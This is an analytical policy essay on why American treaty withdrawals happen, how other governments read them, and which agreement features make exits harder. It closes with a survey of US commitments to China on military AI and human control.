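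Friedman's argument explains the withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal well, since neither ever had broad Republican support. It explains the withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties less well, because the Senate had approved both overwhelmingly. Arms control with an enemy was not among his four principles, and Truman and Eisenhower produced no significant arms control agreements. The old consensus could therefore survive intact without protecting such agreements, which are the kind the United States has left most often in the cases covered here.

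Polarization is also far from complete. Friedrichs and Tama report that James Bryan and Jordan Tama examined nearly 3,000 important congressional votes since the end of the Cold War and found the parties less divided over foreign policy than over domestic policy. Votes in which more than 90 percent of each party took opposite sides were the exception. Myrick considers American foreign policy less polarized than that of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel.

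Competition with China is one area where the parties still agree, but a common rival will not necessarily reunite them on other matters. Myrick's 2021 dissertation, *Partisan polarization and international politics*, used congressional speeches, old opinion polls and a survey experiment, and found that outside threats did little to explain how polarized Americans were. She now sees the parties cooperating on sanctions, defense spending and investment in technology, among other subjects. A new president is therefore unlikely to reverse those policies, but supporting them gives neither party a reason to defend an agreement that limits American weapons.

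## What other governments infer from a withdrawal

After an American withdrawal, other governments must decide how much less to trust the next American promise. Treaty records since 1945 suggest that when a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members later join slightly fewer treaties with it, while countries outside the treaty join about as many as before. Russian and Chinese officials draw a much harsher conclusion in public, but both governments have kept urging the United States to make new commitments.

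### Whose reputation suffers

An actor's reputation is what others expect it to do, based on what it has done. The actor can be a country, a party or a leader, and what other governments expect after an exit depends on which of these they hold responsible. In March 2021, just after Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, a foreign government that blamed the first exit on the country as a whole would have expected another sooner or later, under a president of either party. A government that blamed the Republican Party would have expected another exit only under a Republican president, and one that blamed Trump would have expected it only if he returned to office.

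Trump returned to office and withdrew again on his first day. Other governments could blame Trump or his party, and the second withdrawal fits both explanations equally well. Only a different Republican president could show which is right. George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is some evidence against blaming Trump alone, but it was in a different decade and on a different subject.

A government that blames Trump for a withdrawal when the real cause is his party will trust the next Republican president too much. If it instead blames the whole country for a withdrawal that Trump caused, it will pass up useful agreements with his successors.

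### How far a reputation reaches

Scholars also disagree about how much a broken commitment in one area should affect trust in another. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country's commitments are interdependent. On this view, a government that watched the United States leave the Paris Agreement should also trust it less about missiles. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a country has several reputations, which vary with the subject and the partner. It could be dependable on aviation but not on arms control, and other governments would learn the difference.

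Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility*, doubted that past conduct matters much. He argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly issued ultimatums over Berlin and let the deadlines pass. Press found that American and British officials still took his threats more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

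Jonathan Mercer reached a similarly skeptical conclusion in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), but for a psychological reason. He argued that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they like to its circumstances. So an enemy that backs down rarely gets a reputation for weakness, because its opponents assume it had no choice. The same tendency could make treaty withdrawals more damaging, however. A rival that valued a treaty would attribute an American withdrawal to American character and give the United States little credit for its years of compliance.

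Press and Mercer both studied threats, which are usually tested within days or months, when the balance of power is easy to see. A treaty may have to last for decades, and today's interests are a poor guide to those of 2040. Still, their approach would have served Russia well in 2001. Russia had no earlier American withdrawal from a major arms control treaty to learn from, but it could see that Congress had voted for a missile defense and that the United States was much stronger.

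### What happens to later treaties

These theories differ on who should react to an exit. If an exit reveals that a country is unreliable, every government should become more wary of it, because withdrawals are public. If governments look only at present interests, the exit itself should change nothing. Schmidt, whose count of treaty withdrawals showed how rare they are, tested both predictions on the 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty while others stayed. He compared how the remaining members and countries outside the treaty treated that state before and after it left.

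His measure was the number of treaties another country ratified each year that the withdrawing country had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's score toward the United States that year was four.

Ratifications could fall after an exit because governments were signing fewer treaties with everyone, so Schmidt used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among outsiders from the change among members. Suppose that members ratified an average of 2.0 such treaties a year before an exit and 1.7 afterward, while outsiders went from 2.0 to 1.9. The outsiders' drop of 0.1 measures the general slowdown, and only the remaining 0.2 of the members' drop counts as the effect of the exit. To make the comparison fair, he matched each member with outsiders that had similar trade with the withdrawing country,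 similar power and political systems, and a similar record of joining treaties with it.

In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it than expected from a comparison with states outside the treaty. The gap was 5.3 percent after one year and peaked at 9.8 percent after four. For an average treaty, with about 25 members, this meant about 339 ratifications over seven years instead of 368. The outside states' behavior did not change significantly.

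Schmidt's explanation for this pattern is that governments learn mostly from what happens to them. The remaining members have to defend the treaty in public, deal with the diplomatic consequences and bear whatever burdens the exit imposes. The pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that an exit simply informs the world that a country is unreliable, since outsiders get the same news. It also fits poorly with the idea that exits are only a symptom of diverging interests, because cooperation should then have started to fall before the announcement. Schmidt found no general sign of that when he repeated the analysis with false dates two years earlier.

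Exits did more damage when the leaver was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, or when the treaty was the charter of an international organization. Exits from economic and security treaties, which can hurt the other members directly, also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had much less effect on economic and security cooperation. These effects across subjects were weaker when Schmidt left out treaties that belonged to both groups, so they are less certain than the main result.

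The study also found that the effect was about the same whether or not the withdrawing country later changed leaders. This suggests that other governments blame the country and not just its leader, so a new president would still be affected by a predecessor's withdrawal. Schmidt's main example, however, suggests that the leader matters. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of a NATO agreement on the status of allied troops. The other members began joining fewer treaties with France that year, but by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death, they were joining as many as before.

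The French case illustrates the difference between members and outsiders. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk heard that de Gaulle wanted American troops out of France, he asked him whether this applied to the soldiers buried there. American and West German officials sought tougher terms from France in later negotiations, although President Lyndon Johnson had ordered no retaliation. The Soviet ambassador in Paris, by contrast, said his government would be happy to sign an alliance or a nonaggression treaty with France. Schmidt searched two months of *The Japan Times* and found 46 articles mentioning France and NATO, but no statement on the crisis by a Japanese official.

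The study is the best available, but it fits the American exits imperfectly. It excludes bilateral treaties, including the ABM Treaty, because the records often do not show which country ended them. Only nine of the 222 exits it covers were from security treaties. The data end in 2010, before Trump's withdrawals, and would have excluded the Iran deal anyway because it was not a treaty. Joining a convention with a hundred other members also takes little trust in any one of them. A government deciding whether to give up weapons in return for an American promise needs far more trust in the United States, so losing that trust could have a larger effect there than the study's average of 7.9 percent.

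### China as a member and as an outsider

China belonged to the Paris Agreement and took part in the Iran deal, but it was never a party to the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties. If it behaves like the average country in Schmidt's data, the exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement should have made it somewhat less willing to cooperate with the United States, and the other three should have made little difference. The Paris exits should have done little harm outside environmental policy. On this reading, the Iran exit should worry Chinese negotiators most, because it concerned security and they had helped to make the deal.

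The expected effect is small in any case. A drop of 7.9 percent means that a government joins about twelve treaties when it would otherwise have joined thirteen. That would be easy to overlook among the other things that have damaged relations between China and the United States since 2018.

But the United States left the INF Treaty partly to build missiles against China, and leaving the ABM Treaty freed it to build defenses that Chinese missiles might one day have to get past. Most countries outside a treaty lose little when a member leaves, so their average reaction is a poor guide to China's. China could respond to new American missiles without believing that the United States had broken a promise, since the promise had been to Russia. For those two treaties, Press's emphasis on present power probably explains Chinese behavior better than any theory of reputation.

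China's membership in the Iran deal matters more if its officials look at how the United States treats its partners. As a party to the deal, China saw the United States leave even though international inspectors said Iran was complying. This gave China the kind of direct experience Schmidt considers most important, though the withdrawal mainly hurt Iran.

### What foreign publics believe

Treaty records omit agreements that governments never tried to negotiate because they doubted that the United States would keep them. Surveys offer indirect evidence about such doubts. The main ones test how foreigners react to American polarization rather than to a withdrawal, so they provide evidence about why people might expect the United States to break a promise.

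*The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports a survey of about 2,000 adults in Britain in October 2018, five months after Trump left the Iran deal. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy, another read that they increasingly disliked each other, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

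Reading about policy disagreement made people about 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable future partner, and 5 points less likely to agree that it tends to do what is right in international politics. Both effects are small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Reading about mutual dislike had no statistically significant effect. Myrick concludes that allies worry more about policy swinging from one president to the next than about Americans disliking one another.

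She also found no significant effect on whether people thought the United States would keep its existing promises, and infers that polarization mainly threatens future partnerships. But the difference between the two is smaller than this suggests. Reading about policy disagreement lowered belief that the United States would defend Britain by 0.13 points on the scale, compared with 0.18 for willingness to join it in future agreements. Answers to the other question about existing promises barely changed, perhaps because the control group already tended to think that the United States no longer kept its commitments to foreign countries, which left little room for a decline.

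Webley-Brown and Sukin's *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (2025) reports a later survey that covered more countries. In August 2024, about 6,000 people in the United States, Australia, Britain, India and Israel each read a description of an imaginary American government in 2028, with randomly chosen features. They then said how favorably they viewed it and whether they could rely on its promise to protect their country from nuclear threats. For the second question, Americans judged promises to allies instead.

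| Feature of the imaginary government | Change in favorable views (percentage points) | Change in belief that the promise is reliable (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
| Congress and presidency divided between the parties | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democratic rather than Republican Congress | +4.1 | No significant change |
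| Democratic rather than Republican president | No significant change | No significant change |

Polarization lowered people's opinion of America much more than it lowered their trust in its promise. On average, they did not trust one party's president more than the other's, perhaps because they judged the country's politics as a whole. But respondents whose politics matched the president's party were 7.6 points more likely to consider the promise reliable, a larger difference than polarization made. Liberals who trusted a Democrat and conservatives who trusted a Republican may therefore have canceled each other out in the average. Webley-Brown and Sukin got broadly similar results from 1,590 people in the United States and Britain in June 2025, after Trump returned to office.

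None of these foreign respondents lived in a rival country. For *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022. Half first read about American polarization in text adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, with pictures that included the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. These readers were no more likely than the others to want a more assertive policy toward the United States, even on Taiwan, although many American officials fear that such news encourages China to be more aggressive. These readers also did not expect the United States to become weaker or less active abroad.

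The readers were also just as sure of their predictions about American foreign policy, with both groups rating their confidence at roughly 75 to 80 out of 100. If polarization made the United States look unpredictable to ordinary Chinese people, the readers should have been less confident. But Myrick and Wang asked about American power and assertiveness, and someone can be sure that the United States will remain hostile to China without knowing whether it would keep a treaty.

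They then used a database of news reports to compare how eight rival governments, including those of China, Russia and Iran, treated the United States and other countries before and after the Capitol attack. The rivals became slightly more hostile toward the United States for about ten days. Most of this was mockery and criticism, and it disappeared within weeks. Like the survey, this shows that rivals did not quickly try to exploit American divisions. It does not show whether they became less willing to sign agreements, which would take years to observe.

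Public opinion is more useful evidence about the British government than about the Chinese one, because British voters can punish a prime minister who relies on a partner they distrust. Chinese citizens cannot vote out Xi Jinping, although Myrick and Wang cite research showing that Chinese officials sometimes respond to public opinion. Their online sample in China was also better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. Above all, the officials who would negotiate an arms agreement have intelligence reports, legal advisers and memories of earlier talks. They might learn nothing new from a few paragraphs about American politics, even if reading them would shift a citizen's opinion.

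### What Russian and Chinese officials say

In public, both governments treat the American exits as a single pattern. Three days after the INF Treaty ended, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the United States was trying to get rid of all international agreements that "do not suit it in some way." In *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's opening remarks at the briefing* (Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2019), he also compared the damage to that of the ABM withdrawal. That May, Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) had published a list of complaints under eleven headings, starting with the Iran deal and the INF Treaty.

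The next day Fu Cong, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, made much the same case in Beijing. According to the ministry's *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019), he called the INF exit "another withdrawal from the international obligations" and listed it alongside the Iran deal, the Paris Agreement and the ABM Treaty. He thought the United States had seemed "well prepared" to leave, since it was already planning missile tests, and he dismissed Russian cheating and China's missiles as pretexts.

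Chinese officials have repeated the charge ever since. When Trump gave notice in May 2020 of leaving Open Skies, a treaty China never joined, Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused the United States of a "breaching of international commitments" (China Daily, 2020). Zhao criticized the exit again when it took effect that November (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *China lashes out at U.S. withdrawal from open skies treaty*, 2020). In January 2026, his colleague Mao Ning said of Trump's order to leave 66 international bodies that it was "not the first time" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 8, 2026*, 2026).

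The most considered Chinese statement is a November 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It accuses "a certain country" of undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements, and describes China's nuclear policy as the most stable and predictable of any nuclear power's.

These statements are partly propaganda, and some are misleading. The United States did not breach the Open Skies Treaty by leaving it under the treaty's withdrawal clause. Ryabkov said Russia had never hidden the 9M729 missile, but Russia acknowledged it only after the Trump administration had named it. Fu refused to say whether Russia had cheated, which made it easier to group the INF withdrawal with the Paris one. China's claim to be predictable may be fair when applied to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first,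 but it is much harder to accept for the size of its arsenal, which roughly tripled between 2020 and mid-2024 by the Pentagon's estimates.

Propaganda can still be sincere, and the way to find out is to look for statements that were inconvenient to make or actions that hurt the government's own interests. When reporters asked Fu why China would not join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, he had just listed four American exits and could easily have blamed American unreliability. He instead cited the size of the American and Russian arsenals and pointed out that Britain and France took the same position. This suggests that the exits were not what kept China away, but it is not conclusive, because the argument about arsenals also made China look restrained and put the burden on Washington.

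The following June, Fu's ministry came closer to citing distrust when its spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said that American claims to want to negotiate in good faith felt "extremely ridiculous and even surreal," according to DW's *China to skip US-Russian nuclear talks* (2020). But China had already refused to take part for the reason Fu gave, so her remark was probably an insult rather than an explanation of Beijing's decision.

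Russia's conduct also contradicts its harshest language. In July 2020 Ryabkov told TASS that Russia did not see the United States "as a partner who is able to negotiate" (quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Sergei Lavrov is Right* (2026), an opinion article that agrees with him). Seven months later Russia agreed to extend New START. Even after suspending the treaty in 2023, it offered to keep observing the limits if Trump did the same (*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026)). On the day the treaty expired, China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to respond positively to the offer and resume talks with Russia (CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty* (2026)).

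Putin's offer suggests that he thought an American promise was worth something, but it did not require much trust. Each country could have watched the other's missile silos by satellite and stopped complying with the limits as soon as the other did. Russia had also stopped allowing inspections, so the United States would have had to trust Russia just as much.

Private conversations would be better evidence than press briefings, but few have become public. In one, during the nuclear talks, an Iranian diplomat asked William Burns why another administration would not simply abandon the deal. He asked this in private, with no audience to win over, and years before Trump withdrew. Iran went ahead with the deal in 2015 despite the doubt. Trump's withdrawal did not stop Iran from negotiating with the United States, but it led Iran to ask for more, first guarantees in 2021 and then American action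 before talks in 2026.

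## Which features make an agreement harder to leave

In 2021 Iran sought guarantees that would have made it harder for the United States to leave a deal again. In 2026 it sought early American steps, which could only reduce Iran's losses if the United States left. Other governments can pursue both aims when they negotiate. Senate approval, long notice periods, statutes and support from both parties may make leaving harder, while step-by-step exchange and inspection mostly protect the country that stays.

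### Legal form

A treaty might outlast an executive agreement because winning two thirds of the Senate takes effort and concessions that a president would be unlikely to make for a promise he did not mean to keep. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested whether treaties last longer. He used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements, to track American agreements concluded from 1982 on, and counted an agreement as over when it dropped off the list. His earlier draft puts the number of agreements at 7,966.

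Nyarko used survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates what share of the agreements still in force end each year, so it can include agreements that have not ended yet. If, for example, 2 percent of the remaining treaties and 4 percent of the remaining executive agreements ended every year, 67 percent of the treaties but only 44 percent of the executive agreements would still be in force after 20 years. Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he allowed for the president, the partner country, the subject and how divided the government was.

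His data contain none of the six exits. The ABM Treaty was too old to include, the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement came too late, and the INF and Open Skies treaties were still in force when the data ended in 2012.

The result may also have a simpler explanation, since governments write many executive agreements to last only a short time. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) examined 76 agreements involving the United States from a random sample of the United Nations treaty series. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have an end date and to deal with conditions that were hard to predict. For example, the United States and Taiwan had made four agreements on sales of surplus American crops by 1967, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's measure counts the end of each agreement as a failure, although the trade continued.

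Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list also does not record why an agreement ended or who ended it. START I dropped off the list after running its full term, just as it would have if the United States had withdrawn. The INF Treaty stayed on the list while Russia was secretly violating it. Nyarko replies that an expiry date can reflect doubts about reliability, since governments that distrust each other may prefer short agreements. Swaine accepts this but thinks nobody can tell how often it happens, or which side the doubts concern.

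Even if treaties do last longer, Senate approval may not be the reason. Swaine suggests that presidents may choose the treaty form when they already have the votes, and that senators may insist on it for agreements with large benefits or drawbacks. Such agreements might last longer in any form. This explanation is more convincing, because a later president can leave a treaty as easily as an executive agreement. A foreign government should therefore value a Senate vote mainly as evidence of American support, and much less as a barrier to leaving.

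Few foreign governments seem to have insisted on a Senate vote. According to Swaine, it was the Senate that wanted SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement with the Soviet Union, to be a treaty. In 2002 Russia demanded binding commitments, but it was American senators who demanded that they be made in a treaty, which became the Moscow Treaty. The Philippines did want the Senate to approve an agreement on American bases there, but the United States resisted.

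### Notice periods

A notice period gives allies and Congress time to object, and it may give the next president a chance to cancel the exit. Under the Vienna Convention, a government can take back its notice before the withdrawal takes effect. A presidential term lasts 48 months, so if the notice period is N months, a president must give notice in the first 48 − N months to complete the exit within that term. The last column of the table applies each notice period to the five exits that required notice, using the actual notice dates.

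| Notice period | Last month to give notice | Share of the term | Exits still pending when the term ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42nd | 87.5% | None |
| 12 months | 36th | 75% | Open Skies |
| 24 months | 24th | 50% | INF, Open Skies, first Paris exit |

If the agreements had required 24 months' notice, Biden could have canceled three of Trump's withdrawals. But the INF exit would have had only 13 days left when Biden took office, and a president who knew about the longer wait would have started sooner. Trump announced that exit in October 2018, and if he had given notice the same day, the 24 months would have ended before he left office. A president who wins a second term has 96 months, and can complete an exit with 24 months' notice if he starts in the first 72.

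These shares show how much of a term is available for an exit, not how likely a president is to leave. A notice period is least effective against a president who takes office determined to leave, as Trump did in 2025, when he gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement after a week. Even if an exit is still pending at the next inauguration, the new president has to want to cancel it. Biden might not have cancelled the Open Skies withdrawal even if the 120 days had not been skipped. A required wait before notice, like the one in Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, adds protection only until it ends.

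A notice period of 48 months or more would prevent any president from completing an exit in a single term, but *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports that periods of six or twelve months are the most common.

The main weakness of any notice period is that a government can stop meeting its obligations before the period ends, as the United States did with the INF Treaty. Legally, those obligations continue throughout the period, and the country remains responsible for any breach even after it has left. This matters most where a court or arbitrator can hear a complaint. The United States has also ignored a notice period entirely, claiming immediate withdrawal from a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over consular rights. The protocol had no withdrawal clause, so the Vienna Convention's rule would have required twelve months' notice.

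Some agreements keep certain duties in force after a country leaves. Many investment treaties protect existing foreign investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends. An arms agreement could likewise forbid a country from deploying a banned weapon for several years after it leaves. But investors can often take a government to arbitration, while a rival that saw the weapon deployed could usually only protest or respond in kind.

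### Statutes and support from both parties

A statute stays in force after a president withdraws from an agreement, and approval by Congress may also discourage withdrawal. Oona Hathaway has argued that a president would usually find an agreement approved by both houses of Congress harder to leave than a treaty. Nyarko's result would suggest the opposite. Nyarko notes that other scholars doubt Hathaway's argument, partly because Koremenos found withdrawal clauses in about 70 percent of a sample of agreements. A president could use such a clause whatever form the agreement took.

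A statute can forbid the Pentagon to build a weapon even after the president leaves an agreement, but it cannot bind the other country. Congress would therefore probably let the president lift the ban if the other country cheated or left. If the president alone decided whether it had cheated, he could escape the statute almost as easily as the agreement. Requiring Congress to confirm the finding would make the ban harder to lift, but it would also slow the American response to real cheating.

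Congress can undermine an agreement as well as protect it. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that Congress can put the United States in breach by refusing to pass the laws or provide the money that a treaty requires. Existing statutes can also make an exit easier, as the unrepealed sanctions laws did when Trump left the Iran deal.

Support from both parties also protects an agreement, by making the next president less likely to want to leave. The record fits this idea fairly well for the first change of party in the White House after each agreement. The United States stayed in New START and the three older treaties through that change, but left the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement.

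Early support is much less useful for predicting what will happen decades later. By the time Trump left the INF Treaty, few of the senators who had voted for it were still in office. Winning votes from the other party can also require terms that the foreign government will not accept, as Obama might have found with Iran. Besides the original vote, a foreign government should look for people in both parties who still gain from the agreement, such as military commanders who value its inspections.

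### Step-by-step exchange

Two rivals can divide a bargain into small steps, so that neither gives up much before it receives something in return. If each agrees to scrap 100 missiles, a side that scraps all 100 first risks getting nothing back. Taking turns scrapping ten at a time limits that risk to ten missiles.

Small steps also give each side a reason to continue. Suppose each step sets back the country taking it by 1 unit and benefits the other country by 3. If both countries take a step, each ends the round 2 units better off. A country that cheats by accepting its partner's step without taking its own gains 3 units instead of 2. But if the partner then stops cooperating, the cheater loses the 2 units it would have gained in each later round, so cheating leaves it worse off if even one more round was otherwise certain to follow.

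In the last round, a country can cheat without losing any future cooperation. If both countries know which round is the last, each expects the other to cheat in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and cooperation can unravel back to the first round. Cooperation is more stable if there is always a good chance of another round. If cheating gains g, each future round of cooperation is worth b, and the chance of continuing after each round is p, then cooperating is the better choice when p is greater than g / (g + b). In the example, g is 1 and b is 2, so the chance has to be more than one in three. If cheating gained 10, perhaps because it brought a lasting military advantage, the chance would have to be more than five in six. An approaching American election could easily lower the chance below that.

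The crop sales to Taiwan worked much like this. Each agreement was short, and the prospect of another gave both governments something to lose. Small steps also limit the losses when an exchange fails, as they did for Iran under the June 2026 memorandum.

Some concessions cannot be divided or taken back. A country that reveals how its weapons work, for example, cannot undo the disclosure. The method also fails if the two sides cannot agree on which of them did not take a step.

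### Inspection

Inspection does little to stop a government from withdrawing, and it isn't needed to detect a formal withdrawal, which is public. It is more useful against a government that stays in an agreement and secretly stops complying. Koremenos argues that monitoring lets countries respond to cheating in kind, even when an agreement provides no formal punishment. This makes step-by-step exchange safer, because each side can check that the other has taken its step.

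An inspector's warning is of little use unless it comes early enough for other governments to act on. If inspectors had noticed a violation of the Iran deal within a month, other governments would have had about eleven months to respond before Iran had enough material for a bomb. Before the deal, the same warning would have left them only one or two months. Bringing back American sanctions could take up to 180 days, so the limits on Iran's program mattered as much as the inspections.

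Inspectors can also miss a violation if they may visit only the sites that a government has listed, as under the INF Treaty. A government can also shut inspectors out, as Iran partly did in 2021 and Russia did under New START. This warns the other side but leaves it guessing about what is happening inside.

### The case for an easy exit

Making an agreement harder to leave may also make it harder to reach. Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. A government unsure how an agreement will turn out is more likely to join, and may promise more, if it knows it can leave. But once the agreement is in force, the same clause tempts governments to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Governments that expect their partners to leave may then put less into complying themselves.

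A strict withdrawal clause can keep out governments that were never serious. But if it is too strict, negotiations may fail, or governments may break the agreement when complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome. A secret breach is worse for partners than an announced withdrawal, because they keep restricting themselves without getting the promised restraint in return. Russia secretly breached the INF Treaty even though it could lawfully have left, so a withdrawal clause does not guarantee that a government will leave openly instead of cheating.

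Agreements that provide no way out have a mixed record of keeping members in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and returned soon afterward. Indonesia and the UN both treated its absence as a pause in participation. When North Korea tried to leave a human rights covenant in 1997, the UN held that it could not. North Korea appears to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report. It remained a party, but that does not mean it respected the rights in the covenant.

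Governments also use easy exits less often than one might fear. Helfer counted 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, of which only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member through withdrawal. A government can also use the threat of leaving to change an organization from within. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed them to change, and later rejoined both.

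Longer notice periods do not necessarily deter governments from signing an agreement. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. A long period restricts each member's freedom to leave, but it also protects that member from a sudden exit by the others. Only about 2 percent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, required more than twelve months' notice, so the finding depends on few cases. Signing an environmental agreement also usually risks much less than giving up weapons. Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had accepted before, which might make an unusually long notice period harder for them to accept.

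Negotiators can reduce the conflict between flexibility and durability by making an agreement short but hard to leave while it lasts. A two-year agreement with 24 months' notice would give neither side a lawful way to leave early, but both would be free after two years. The 1962 coffee agreement, which Koremenos describes, used a fixed term to settle a dispute over export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. When the term ended, the governments renegotiated the quotas, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

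The disadvantage of a fixed term is that the agreement ends unless enough governments still want it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But New START lapsed without a replacement.

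## How durable American commitments on AI would be

The United States has not yet promised a rival anything about AI that would require a significant sacrifice. Its promises to China cover talking, sharing warnings and keeping humans involved in military decisions, and none is legally binding. Even if they all last, China will learn little about how long Washington would keep a substantial limit on building or using AI.

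### What Washington has promised

In 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to test their military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch it off. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. More than 50 governments joined the United States, but China did not. Because the declaration is a political commitment, a government can abandon it without notice.

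President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order was domestic, but its revocation matters to foreign governments because private companies build most advanced AI, so Washington could keep an international limit only by regulating them. If Biden had promised China that American developers would report their tests, Trump could have stopped the reports by revoking the order, without withdrawing from any agreement.

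In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, but it left office without ratifying it. The convention doesn't cover national defense, and a party can withdraw without giving a reason on about three months' notice. If the United States had been a party in January 2025, Trump could have given notice on his first day and been out by May 1.

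American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they held no second round before Biden left office. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the talks planned for September 2026 would be the first under Trump. The earlier talks stopped for more than two years without either government announcing an exit.

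In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached one understanding, on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This required nothing new of the United States, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions.

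Trump and Xi made the best-documented promise during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own statement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The statements match almost word for word, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence." Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed that the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

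Neither statement explains what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research institute, saw the emphasis on working-level talks as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized." Regular contact between officials can continue after a friendship between two presidents ends, but the Geneva talks lapsed even though they were also between officials.

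### The Shenzhen understanding

The newest promise, on military AI, is the least certain. The main evidence for it is Treasury Secretary Bessent's CNBC interview on November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met. AsiaOne reports that he called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip and said competition over AI would not affect it.

By contrast, the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents human control of AI only as something Xi called for. He said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." The article doesn't mention military AI or an agreement about it, though it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

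The leaders may have reached an understanding that China chose not to publicize, or Bessent may have made a friendly exchange sound like an agreement. The White House may also have overstated an agreement in September. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), it announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." China still called it AI in its own statement.

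Apparently neither government has published a text of the Shenzhen understanding. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent did not define human involvement. If an AI system picked 500 targets and an officer approved them all with one click, a human would have been involved. A promise this vague could last for decades without preventing anything, because neither side could show that the other had broken it.

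On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose attempts to regulate AI and would not let them succeed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he rejected "robust" regulation, but Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation. "Robust" would mean he objected to strict rules of any kind, and "globalist" would mean he objected mainly to international rules. Either version would rule out a treaty that limits how powerful AI systems may become.

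The speech is consistent with the understanding Bessent described, because a president can insist that officers make the decision to attack and still want American companies to build AI as fast as they can. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. But Xi also urged the other leaders to adopt AI more widely, so he wasn't asking anyone to slow down either.

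| Promise | Legal form | Published text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Political commitment | Yes | Unclear under Trump |
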